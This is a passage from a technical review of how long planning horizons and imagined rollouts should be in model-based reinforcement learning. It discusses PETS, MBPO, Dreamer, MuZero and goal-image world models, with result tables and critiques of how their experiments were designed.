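| Walker2D | 7,720 | 105 | 6,310 |
| Hopper | 3,232 | 261 | 818 |
| Ant | 12,115 | 8,074 | 4,340 |

The recommended horizon for this planner is about 30 steps, which is too short to include a fall at step 35. Replanning at every step may not prevent the fall, because it may already be unavoidable by the time it is within 30 steps. A 100-step plan includes both the fall and much of the reward lost afterward, so the planner avoids falling. Lengthening the horizon to 100 steps alone raised the return on Walker2D by a factor of 60.

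On Ant, by contrast, the longer horizon halved the return. Ant has four legs and is hard to topple, so it had less to gain from planning further ahead. Because the model was exact, the likely cause of the drop is the search. The same planner and model thus needed a long horizon on Walker2D and a shorter one on Ant. A good terminal value could have accounted for Walker2D's risk of falling without the extra 70 steps.

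Planning 80 steps ahead helps an agent avoid a fall only if its model can predict the fall. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of handling early termination with learned models, including assigning zero reward after a predicted fall and adding a penalty for it, but none succeeded.

*Understanding the Asymptotic Performance of Model-Based RL Methods* (Whitney and Fergus, 2018) appears to contradict the benchmark's conclusion. Whitney and Fergus investigated why model-based agents ended up behind model-free ones, using experiments on two simulated robot tasks to separate the effect of the model from that of the planner. They found that horizons longer than the usual ones were important. They also replaced the step-by-step model with a multi-step one that predicts the distant state directly, and their agents then matched or exceeded the best model-free results of the time.

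The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Wang and colleagues mostly measured how changing only H affects a given planner and model. Whitney and Fergus also improved the long predictions, and the longer horizon then helped. A best horizon of 20 to 40 steps is therefore specific to particular models, planners and tasks, and better models can change it.

### Planning towards a goal image

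For many planners published in 2026, the user supplies an image of the desired end state, such as a cube in its target position, instead of a reward to add up. LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues (2026), is the usual starting point. It encodes each camera image as 192 numbers and learns to predict the next set of numbers from the agent's actions. To plan, it also encodes the goal image and picks the action sequence whose final predicted state is closest to the goal.

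This distance partly substitutes for a terminal value, but it does not come from experience of which states lead to the goal. A state can closely resemble the goal image and still be many actions away from it.

*Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard planner settings. One planning step is a block of five actions and the horizon is five steps, so a plan covers 25 actions. The cross-entropy method draws 300 candidates and refines them for 30 rounds. The agent executes all 25 actions before it plans again. A test episode allows 50 actions, so the agent makes only two plans and can correct its mistakes only once.

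*ProWorld* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model arranges its latent states, so that later states in a recorded trajectory lie closer to the goal than earlier ones. It also adds to the score, which includes the distance to the goal at the end of the rollout, smaller terms for the closest approach and the average distance along the way. The paper varies the horizon on one task, in which a robot arm has to move a cube.

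| Planning horizon, in steps | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | 15 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Success rate | 66% | 78% | 74% | 68% | 60% |

This is the textbook rise and fall, and Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that accumulate along the rollout. The design of the test may also explain it. Each goal is a state that occurred 25 actions later in a recording, so the best horizon is exactly the distance to the goal. A plan of 15 actions may stop short of the goal, while a plan of 75 or 100 runs past the end of the 50-action episode. A plan that long can score well on final distance by reaching the goal after the episode has ended. The terms for closest approach and average distance reduce this problem but do not remove it.

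The scoring terms other than final distance matter about as much as the horizon. When Liu and colleagues scored plans by final distance alone at the best horizon, five steps, success dropped from 78% to 62%. That is close to the success rate at 20 steps with the full score.

The differences in the sweep are also small for the number of test episodes. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per setting. The gap between 78% and 74% would then be two episodes, and chance could shift each rate by about six points. Random actions succeed in 42% of episodes on this task. The drop from five steps to 20 is probably real, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

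A better latent space can also shorten the horizon an agent needs. *Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWorldModel with two extra objectives, recovering the previous state from the next state and the action, and recovering the action from two successive states. At the standard horizon of five steps, success rose from 66.5% to 82.6% on the cube task and from 57.7% to 80.7% on a task with drawers, buttons and windows. Gains on three simpler tasks were small or absent. These averages are more reliable than the ProWorld sweep because they cover three training runs with five evaluations of 50 episodes each. The paper reports that the new model also allows a shorter horizon and fewer rounds of search. Training the original model on its errors over several steps, without the extra objectives, produced no clear gain at the five-step horizon (71.0% on the cube task and 53.6% on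 the other).

### Distant goals

Du and colleagues studied goals that lie well beyond the end of the plan. Their model, like Whitney and Fergus's, can predict across several actions in one jump, in this case one to five blocks. Training starts with single blocks and adds longer sequences in stages, because training on all lengths from the start generally gave worse results.

The test environment was TwoRoom, where a dot has to move from one room to another through a single door. The goals were 25 to 100 steps away in a recorded trajectory.

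| Distance to the goal, in steps | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, one block at a time | 88% | 58% | 34% | 36% |
| New model, whole plan in one jump | 90% | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| New model, best way of splitting the plan | 96% | 80% | 70% | 68% |

The headline gain on TwoRoom, from 36% to 68% at 100 steps, is somewhat inflated because Du and colleagues tried five ways of splitting a plan into jumps and reported the best one for each task and distance, chosen after seeing the results. Even the worst of the five reached 52% at 100 steps, so success on TwoRoom improved regardless of the split. The gains at the same distance were modest on the other two tasks, from 42% to 50% for moving a cube and from 8% to 12% for pushing a T-shaped block into place.

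The planning horizon stayed at 25 actions throughout, so the result is evidence that better predictions over a fixed horizon help with distant goals. It doesn't show whether a longer horizon would help. The 50-action limit also stayed the same, even for goals that the recorded agent had taken 100 steps to reach, so some of the failures on distant goals may come from running out of actions.

Singh (2026) independently reimplemented LeWorldModel in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* and found that such details strongly affect the results. Maes and colleagues published two conflicting sets of test conditions. Their released model reached 84% on TwoRoom when the goal was 25 steps away and the agent had 50 steps, but 14% when the goal was 100 steps away and the agent had 150. Singh also found that recordings in the TwoRoom dataset have at most 101 frames, so a goal 100 steps ahead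 is possible only from the first frame of recordings where the scripted agent ran out of time. Du and colleagues say they use the same dataset, so their results at 100 steps probably rest on this unusual subset.

Singh then compared three trained models, including the released one. Their one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. For goals 25 steps away, planning worked better with more accurate models. For goals 100 steps away, it worked best with the least accurate model, which succeeded 54% of the time within 50 steps and 80% within 150. The model that had done best on the nearby goals succeeded 20% and 26% of the time. With the two most accurate models, the agent finished further from the goal than an agent that moved at random.

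One possible reason is the score. Singh could read the dot's position from the latent state almost perfectly, so distances between latent states may roughly match straight-line distances across the arena. A planner that minimises such a distance over 25 actions would steer the dot towards the wall nearest the goal, even though the route to the goal goes through the door. Lowering the one-step prediction error would only make the dot reach that wall more reliably. If this explanation is right, the agent needs either a horizon long enough to include the trip through the door or a learned value that reflects it.

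Singh's results call for caution because they come from one small task and a single training run per model. In a test Singh planned in advance, one model did 39 points better when the goal was in the same room as the dot, while a different model did 6 points worse. Du and colleagues also trained with a single random seed, so a similar reversal is possible in their results.

### Language models as world models

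Agents that operate websites and desktop programs can use a language model as their world model. In WebDreamer (Gu et al., 2024, *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*), the language model proposes a few actions, such as clicking a link, and describes how the page would change after each. It then rates how far each imagined result would advance the user's task, and the agent carries out the best-rated action. The rating works somewhat like a terminal value, but it is not trained on the outcomes of the agent's own actions.

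The search problem nearly disappears here, because the agent compares a handful of sensible actions instead of hundreds of random sequences, but prediction errors remain. Mei and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models simulate software and found that they were good at identifying the next state after a single action but much worse at planning a whole procedure. Their method, R-WoM, therefore retrieves relevant tutorials and gives them to the model before it simulates. It beat the baselines by up to 25.3% on a benchmark of desktop tasks and up to 18.1% on a benchmark of web tasks, with the largest advantage in longer simulations.

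"Longer" here means up to four actions, which is short for a robot but not for a web agent. A single click can replace the whole page, so four actions may complete a small web task, while a small physical task would take a robot hundreds of motor commands.

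## How long should imagined rollouts be when they train a policy?

A background planner simulates only during training, so compute is less of a constraint on the length of its rollouts. Model error still limits their length, and so do erratic gradients in some agents, which learn from gradients passed through many simulated steps. Most background planners also learn a value function, so they can account for long-term reward even with one-step rollouts.

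Agents use imagined rollouts in two main ways. MBPO (model-based policy optimization) trains an ordinary model-free learner on each simulated step as if it were extra real data. The Dreamer agents add up the reward along each rollout and train an actor (the policy network) and a critic (the value network) on the total.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which was designed to separate rollout length from task length. Many earlier agents started their rollouts where an episode starts, so practising the late part of a 1,000-step task meant simulating hundreds of steps first. Compounding error made that unreliable, and some researchers tested on shortened tasks instead. MBPO starts each rollout from a real state drawn at random from the agent's stored experience and simulates k steps with the current policy, so even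 a one-step rollout can begin at step 900.

Like PETS, MBPO uses a group of neural networks as its world model. At every simulated step, the agent picks one of the seven networks at random. For each step in the real environment, MBPO generates 400 rollouts and makes 20 to 40 policy updates, which is more updates than usually work for model-free learners.

The learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. SAC learns from single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, whose value it estimates with its own value function. The rollout length k therefore determines which states appear in the training data, but each update still uses the reward from only one step and relies on the value function to estimate the rest of the return.

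### What the return bound implies

Janner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a policy which improves inside the model also improves in reality. They proved that

real return ≥ branched return − 2·r_max·[ γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2)·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) ]

The branched return is the return from following the old policy, which collected the data, in the real environment up to the branching point, and then following the new policy inside the model for k steps. The largest possible reward is r_max. The model error ε_m measures how far the predicted distribution of next states is from the true one, on the old policy's data. The policy shift ε_π measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. Both use total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

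Only the last term grows with k, because each simulated step can add model error. The first term shrinks as k grows. It accounts for the error from starting rollouts in states the old policy reached, and a longer rollout lets the new policy move away from those states.

The guarantee is tightest at k = 0, where the agent does not use its model at all, even though the two effects work in opposite directions. This holds whatever the discount factor and the errors. The parts of the first two terms that depend on k add up to γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ)². One more step lowers that sum by γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ), which is at most ε_π/(1−γ), but raises the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is at least twice that maximum.

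The guarantee is also very loose. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100. Yet when both errors are 0.01, the guarantee allows the real return to fall 204 below the branched return at k = 0 and 208 below it at k = 1.

Much of the pessimism comes from the 2ε_π in the last term. The proof uses the model's error only on the old policy's data, so it has to assume that the error rises steeply as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured the rise by training a model on data from one policy, improving the policy further without retraining the model, and recording the model's error on each later policy. The error grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

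That measurement justifies replacing ε_m + 2ε_π with ε_m′, the model's error under the new policy. An extra step improves the revised bound as long as γ^k·ε_π is larger than ε_m′, where ε_π is the policy shift, so using the model helps whenever its error is smaller than the policy shift. At γ = 0.99, the best rollout length k is 11 if the model error is 90% of the policy shift, 69 if it is half and 230 if it is a tenth.

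Those lengths are far too sensitive, and mostly too long, to use as settings. Janner and colleagues conclude from the revised bound only that some short, non-zero rollout is worth using. Total variation is also a poor measure of model error for robots. Two precise predictions a millimetre apart may not overlap, and they then count as completely different, even though a policy trained on either would behave the same.

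### MBPO's results at different lengths

In practice MBPO uses one-step rollouts on some tasks and lengthens them during training on others. An epoch here is 1,000 real steps.

| Task | Rollout length k | Epochs over which k grows |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Walker2D | 1 | does not grow |
| Hopper | 1 to 15 | 20 to 100 |
| Ant | 1 to 25 | 20 to 100 |
| Humanoid | 1 to 25 | 20 to 300 |

On Walker2D, MBPO uses one-step rollouts, whereas PETS, which plans without a value function, did best with a horizon of 100 steps. MBPO can use such short rollouts because its value function captures that a stumble leads to a fall.

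Janner and colleagues compared rollout lengths on Hopper. Increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but keeping it at 1 retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet the policy learned less well from them than from shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The models of the other robots may be less accurate than Hopper's, so those robots may only tolerate shorter rollouts.

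One simulated step can help this much because the agent's stored experience contains only the outcomes of actions that older policies took. A one-step rollout predicts the outcome of the action the current policy would take in the same state. It also adds enough varied data to support many updates. When Janner and colleagues ran SAC with the same large number of updates but no model, learning sped up only slightly.

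On Ant, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that SAC reached after 3 million, and its final performance was close to that of the best model-free agents. The policies showed little sign of exploiting the model. On Hopper, returns inside the model tracked real returns closely, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return.

### Stopping where the model is unsure

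MBPO's schedule gives every rollout at a given stage of training the same length, wherever it starts. A model is usually accurate near states it has seen often and poor elsewhere, so a single length is too long for some rollouts and too short for others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, an agent that ends each rollout separately, when the model becomes uncertain.

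MACURA measures uncertainty by how much the seven networks disagree about the next state. The first simulated step starts from a real state, so the agent uses disagreement there to judge what counts as familiar. It sets a threshold by taking the 95th percentile of that disagreement, averaging it over training so far and multiplying it by a scaling factor ξ. When a rollout's disagreement passes the threshold, the agent discards that step and ends the rollout. It also limits rollouts to ten steps, because small errors add up even in familiar regions.

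MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most of the five tasks, especially Humanoid and Ant, and often finished above SAC. On Humanoid and Ant, MACURA did better with a lower cap on rollout length than MBPO, whose rollouts grow to 25 steps. This fits the idea that where simulated steps are placed matters more than how many there are, but a difference in exploration confounds the comparison. MACURA explored with random noise that is correlated over time, while MBPO acted without noise. In a separate test on Humanoid, MACURA did substantially worse without that noise.

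The scaling factor ξ also needs tuning for each robot. Frauenknecht and colleagues set it to 0.3 for Walker2D, whose dynamics their model learned poorly, and to 30 for Hopper. If ξ is too high, the policy exploits the model's errors, but the team was surprised to find that learning also becomes unstable if ξ is too low. They suspect that very cautious rollouts cover so few states that the value function overfits to them.

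### Dreamer's blend of short and long rollouts

Dreamer makes different use of a rollout. Its critic estimates the value of every imagined state, and the training target for each one is the λ-return:

V(t) = r(t) + γ·[(1−λ)·v(t+1) + λ·V(t+1)]

Here v is the critic's estimate, V is the target and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At the last imagined state, V equals v. The agent then works backwards, computing each earlier state's target from the target of the state after it. With λ = 0, each of these targets is one imagined reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state. With λ = 1, each is the sum of the imagined rewards up to the end of the rollout plus the critic's estimate for the last state.

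Dreamer uses λ = 0.95 and rollouts of 15 steps. For the first state of a rollout, the full 15-step score gets 49% of the weight, and scores over one to 14 steps share the rest. The average lookahead is 10.7 steps. With this λ, the weights on longer scores shrink by 5% per step, so even an endless rollout would have an average lookahead of only 20 steps.

The imagination horizon stayed at 15 steps from the first Dreamer to DreamerV3, while the objective horizon, which sets how far ahead rewards count, rose from 100 steps to 333.

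The first Dreamer paper, *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), contains the experiment that bears most directly on this choice. The researchers compared three ways of getting behaviour out of a learned world model, on robot control tasks with camera images:

- Dreamer itself, with an actor and a critic
- an actor trained only on the reward inside the rollout, with no critic
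- PlaNet, which plans its actions online and also has no critic

Dream to Control varied the number of imagined steps and compared the final performance of Dreamer, a version of Dreamer without a critic, and PlaNet, which plans online. Dreamer was robust to the length and did well even with short rollouts, because its critic estimates the rewards that come after the rollout ends. The other two agents optimize only the rewards within the rollout. With every agent at 20 steps, Dreamer did best on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

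This result is good evidence that a critic can replace imagined steps. It is weaker evidence about which rollout length is best for an agent with a critic, because performance varied little with length. That robustness does not hold at every length, since Schäfer and colleagues got a poor result with 64 imagined steps on Walker.

One plausible cause of that failure is training on states that do not resemble real ones, though Schäfer and colleagues did not test this. Dreamer trains its actor and critic on every state in the rollout, and with 64 steps about three-quarters of those states lie more than 15 steps from any real observation. The longer lookahead seems a weaker explanation, because with the λ-return the average lookahead for the first state would have risen only from 10.7 steps to about 19.

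### Minecraft

The computer game Minecraft has the widest gap between task length and rollout length. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig deep underground. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025), the *Nature* version of the DreamerV3 study, an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps at a time, which is three-quarters of a second, or 0.04% of a full episode.

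Every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations. None of the other algorithms compared found one, although some got as far as an iron pickaxe. However, the team made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent that samples its actions at random struggles to hold down one button for hundreds of steps.

The objective horizon was also short, at 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps only 5% of its weight. The short horizon is less of a handicap here because the agent earns a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, so the next reward is often much nearer than the diamond. A small weight on a distant reward is also enough to steer the agent when there is no nearer reward to pursue. A task with one reward at the end, or with nearer rewards that lead the agent away from the goal, would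 be a harder test.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human Minecraft play without interacting with the game. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but the model's memory covers only 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%.

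Dreamer 4 did better with imagined practice than with imitation alone, but it is weaker evidence than DreamerV3 of what short rollouts can achieve by themselves. Dreamer 4 first learned to imitate human players, whose recordings already contain the long sequence of steps that leads to a diamond, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover that sequence.

### Gradients that pass through the model

There are reasons besides model error to keep imagined rollouts short. A world model made of neural networks is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an early action would alter every later state and reward. The first Dreamer uses this to train its actor, passing the gradient of the return backwards through the rollout.

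The gradient calculation multiplies together the effects of successive rollout steps. If each step magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.5, the change is about 7.6 times as large after five steps and 38 times as large after nine. Prediction errors grow through the same multiplication, but gradients can grow this way even when the model is perfect. Because the rollouts are random, the magnified gradients also vary widely between rollouts, so their average is noisy.

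Some agents avoid the problem by training the policy without differentiating through the model. MBPO does this, and so does the 2025 version of DreamerV3, whose gradient estimate makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected.

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses a shorter rollout to compute policy gradients than to generate training states. Its agent, DHMBPO, first runs a 20-step rollout from a real state, as MBPO does, to produce states that the current policy would be likely to reach. From those states it runs a separate five-step rollout, adds the critic's estimate at the end, and passes gradients through those five steps only.

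Kubo and colleagues varied the lengths of the two rollouts separately on ten tasks, with eight training runs per setting. For the first rollout they tried 0, 10, 20 and 40 steps, and a fairly long rollout worked better than none. For the second they tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps. Very short rollouts made learning less efficient, while excessively long ones could make the gradient explode and destabilise training, and five steps gave the best balance.

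They also measured the trade-off on trained agents. For each of 2,048 recorded states, they ran 2,048 imagined rollouts and computed the policy gradient at each length. As the rollout lengthened, the gradient came closer to the nine-step reference but varied more between states. The one exception was a task in which a robot finger turns an object, where even the reference gradient was unreliable. Because the reference came from the same learned model, the test cannot detect errors in that model.

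Using both rollouts worked better than using either alone. The version with only the 20-step rollout did particularly badly. Kubo and colleagues liken this version to MBPO, but the comparison is unfair to MBPO because their version made only one policy update per real step, far fewer than MBPO does. With 16 updates per real step, it learned more from each real step but took six times as long to run.

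That difference in updates also gives DHMBPO its main practical advantage, which is shorter training time. DHMBPO took 3.3 to 5.2 hours to train for 500,000 steps on five robot tasks, while MACURA took 33 to 104 hours and learned no more from the same number of steps. DHMBPO's first rollout is always 20 steps long, while MACURA adapts its rollout length up to a maximum of 10. A fixed length can therefore match an adaptive one, at least when the agent also uses gradients from the model.

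The 20-step figure does not carry over to every model. Kubo and colleagues added the same kind of long rollout to an existing agent whose world model is a single deterministic network. With longer rollouts, the agent learned poorly or collapsed partway through training as the critic's error exploded. They suggest that a single network repeats the same mistake at every step, so its errors build up in one direction, whereas errors partly cancel when an agent picks a different network from a group at each step. If so, the useful rollout length depends on whether a model's errors build up or cancel, as well as on their size.

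### A robot study in which longer was better

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, found no upper limit on rollout length in the range they tested. They train a small policy to correct the output of a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The large network stays unchanged and proposes 50 actions at once. The small policy corrects them five at a time, and the world model predicts the result of each group of five, so 50 imagined actions take only ten predictions.

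The team compared imagined rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 actions on a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, and the robot succeeded more often with longer rollouts. They attribute this to longer rollouts being more likely to reach the end of the task. The only reward is a 1 when a learned detector registers success, so a rollout that stops early usually teaches the policy nothing.

Another explanation is that this agent counts no future value at the last prediction of a rollout, so the critic learns from a mixture of targets with and without future value. The share without it depends on the length of the rollout, as the table shows for rollouts that do not end early in success.

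| Imagined actions | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictions | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of targets with no future value | 50% | 20% | 10% |

If a given state is equally likely to appear at any point in a rollout, this mixture acts as an extra discount on the future. With two predictions per rollout, each prediction halves the critic's weight on later value, which cuts the objective horizon to about ten actions. With ten predictions, the limit is about 50 actions. Tang and colleagues note that value can still spread between overlapping rollouts, since a state at the end of one may be in the middle of another, but this only reduces the effect. Their experiment therefore lengthened the objective along with the rollout, and the better results may come as much from the longer objective as from the longer rollouts.

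Tang and colleagues also ran a Dreamer-style agent on the same tasks, with a critic's estimate at the end of each rollout. It succeeded 69.6% of the time, close to the 71.2% of their own method, but they varied the rollout length only for their own method. Their longest rollout was 50 actions, the number that the large network proposes, so they could not have seen a peak at a longer length.

The model's quality probably helped too. The team trained it on its own predictions over several steps, checking them against the correct next state at every position. A version trained only on single steps produced visibly wrong images by step 50 in several tests, and the policy trained inside it succeeded 61.4% of the time.

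## How deep does MuZero need to search?

Before each action, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures inside a learned model, and it later trains its policy to imitate the result of that search. In Atari video games, the search typically reaches about 15 steps ahead, although the model trains on rollouts of only five steps. In most tests, however, searching two steps ahead during training produces about as good a policy as searching much deeper. Deeper search helps most consistently in the board game Go.

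### A model that predicts only what the search needs

MuZero is the successor to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero looks ahead using the real rules of each game. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), uses a learned world model instead, which allows the same method to be applied to Atari games. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record for the average score over 57 Atari games.

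The model consists of three neural networks. An encoder turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden (latent) state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates its value and a policy, which gives each possible action a probability.

To train the networks, MuZero picks a moment from its recorded play, encodes the observation and runs the model forward for five steps, using the actions it really took. At each step it compares three predictions with targets:

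- The predicted reward should match the reward the agent received.
- The predicted policy should match the result of the search that the agent ran at that point in the game.
- The predicted value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari it should match the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows, all discounted.

MuZero's training never compares the hidden state with the real screen or board, so the model can ignore anything that does not affect rewards, values or policies. Researchers call this value equivalence.

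### How the search works

MuZero's planner is Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current state, and each branch is an action that leads to another state. The tree grows by one state in each round of the search, called a simulation:

1. Starting from the root, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest score until it reaches an action it has not tried from that state.
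2. The dynamics network predicts the reward and next hidden state for that action, and the prediction network estimates the new state's policy and value.
3. The search passes this result back along the path. For each action on the path, it adds the predicted rewards from there onwards to the discounted value of the new state, and averages the total into the action's estimated value, Q.

The score in the first step is

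score(a) = Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives action a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a from this state, and N is the total number of tries across all actions. The search rescales Q to between 0 and 1, and c is about 1.25. The second term is larger for actions with high P(a) that the search has rarely tried.

The policy network strongly influences where the search goes. Suppose the search has made 49 tries from a state, and two actions remain untried. If the policy network gives one of them a probability of 20%, its score is 1.25 × 0.2 × 7 = 1.75, and the search will try it soon. If the other has a probability of 1%, its score is 0.09, and the search won't try it as long as any other action has a higher score.

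After the last simulation, MuZero picks its real action at random, giving more weight to the actions that the search tried most often. The policy network then trains to predict the share of tries each action received. It learns to produce directly what took the search many simulations, so the next search starts from a better policy.

### Search depth and the number of simulations

MuZero's search depth varies between simulations instead of being set by a fixed planning horizon H. Each simulation uses the value estimate at the end of its path as the terminal value. Developers set the number of simulations, and the depth depends on which paths those simulations follow.

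With 50 simulations, MuZero could search a single chain of 50 actions or try 50 alternatives for the next action. It can rarely search every possible sequence. In a game with five actions, a tree with every sequence of up to three actions has 155 states, and in Go on a small 9×9 board, covering every pair of opening moves takes about 6,700. MuZero searches deeper than an exhaustive search could by skipping most branches.

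*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured the depth of a standard MuZero search on 26 Atari games. With 50 simulations, the average depth was 14.5 steps, nearly three times the five steps for which the model is unrolled in training. The maximum depth averaged 48.5 steps across the games, so some searches followed almost a single line of actions. Each step covers four frames, so 14.5 steps are about one second of a game that can last 30 minutes.

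MuZero's search depth grows slowly as simulations increase. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) found that a search in 9×9 Go reaches an average depth of about 15 with 400 simulations but needs more than 10,000 to reach 30.

### Thinking time in Go, simulations in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on board games with 800 simulations per move, a search that took about 0.1 seconds. They then gave the trained Go agent up to 10 seconds per move. Longer searches made it much stronger, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. The learned model therefore remained useful in Go in searches about 100 times as long as those in training.

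In Atari, by contrast, agents trained with 50 simulations per move improved only slightly as the search increased to about 100 simulations, after which their average score levelled off and then fell slightly. They also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network with no lookahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model is less accurate than the Go model, and that the policy network has already absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, in which case even a perfect model might add little.

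Search did matter during Atari training. In Ms. Pacman, replacing MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, led to slower learning and a much lower final score, even with the same network size and amount of training. With search, MuZero learned an effective policy using only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. More simulations gave faster learning and higher scores.

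### What the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the uses of MuZero's search by switching them off one at a time. They tested eight tasks, with ten training runs per task:

- Ms. Pacman and Hero, two Atari games
- Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with randomly generated mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable
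- 9×9 Go
- three simulated robot tasks, in which the Acrobot pendulum has to swing up, a cheetah has to run and a humanoid has to stand

Full MuZero solved 97% of the Sokoban puzzles and won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. The search used 150 simulations in Go, 25 in Sokoban, 10 in Minipacman and 50 in the other tasks.

On a scale where 0% is an untrained agent and 100% is full MuZero, an agent that looked only one step ahead during training and did not search at test time reached a median of 46.7% across the tasks. Using deep search only to compute training targets raised this to 68.5%. Using it only to choose actions during training, which changes the data the agent learns from, gave 66.7%. Doing both gave 90.3%, still without search at test time. Adding search at test time accounts for the remaining 9.7 points.

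The medians hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Search for both | Search for targets only | Search for data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100% | 92% | 109% |
| Minipacman | 97% | 68% | 105% |
| Cheetah | 95% | 89% | 76% |
| Ms. Pacman | 93% | 46% | 58% |
| Sokoban | 88% | 69% | 0% |
| Humanoid | 88% | 77% | 86% |
| 9×9 Go | 56% | 49% | 35% |
| Acrobot | 33% | 0% | 28% |

Agents that never searched at test time did well on six tasks, but they scored about two-thirds lower than full MuZero on Acrobot and won 40% of the time on Go, compared with 72% for full MuZero. On Sokoban, agents needed search to compute the training targets, since an agent with one-step targets solved no puzzles even when it used a full search to gather data.

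### Two steps of depth

To isolate the effect of depth, Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, and kept the number of simulations the same. When a simulation reached the limit, the search used the value estimate there. For Go, this test and the later one on training simulations used five runs instead of ten.

Search depth made little difference in most tasks. Searching two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and Go, and hurt in Minipacman. Depth had no measurable effect in Cheetah, Humanoid or Hero, though very deep trees looked somewhat worse in Hero. Deeper search may hurt in Minipacman because the ghosts move partly at random, while MuZero's model predicts a single future for each sequence of actions.

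In Go the rank correlation between depth and performance was 0.96, so deeper trees produced stronger policies with great regularity. (A rank correlation measures how consistent an effect is, not how large.)

The result is less surprising given how MuZero learns values. In the seven tasks other than Go, it trains its value estimates on targets that include 10 to 50 steps of real reward from the agent's recorded play, whatever the search depth. The estimates at the end of a two-step search therefore still reflect rewards far beyond those two steps.

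The depth test measures how good a policy network the search produces, because agents searched during training but not at test time. It gives no information about how deep MuZero has to search while playing, so it doesn't show that two steps are enough. In Go, the baseline for "reasonable performance" was an agent with a 40% win rate, not the full MuZero with 72%.

Another experiment simplified the search. Below a chosen depth, the agent sampled actions from its policy network instead of using the scoring formula, so most of the tree became plain rollouts. This made no difference outside Go, and the evidence for a difference in Go was borderline.

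The number of simulations during training mattered more. It strongly affected performance in all eight tasks, although the agent could learn well with two simulations in Ms. Pacman, and very large numbers reduced performance in many tasks. Extra simulations probably help partly because they let the search compare more of the immediate actions, and compare them more reliably, even if no path gets longer.

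### More search at test time

Hamrick and colleagues then varied the search used by trained agents at test time, in every environment except Go. Full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that did not search. Larger searches added little. With more simulations, performance improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, worsened in Minipacman, and showed no clear trend in the other four tasks. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the normal agent, possibly because model errors compound in larger searches.

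A test of this explanation let the agents search with the true simulator. With 25, 125 or 625 simulations, the median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with more than double the score at 625 simulations. But the simulator also reveals when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't work out from the few frames it sees. A perfect model removed the loss at 625 simulations but did little to make larger searches worthwhile.

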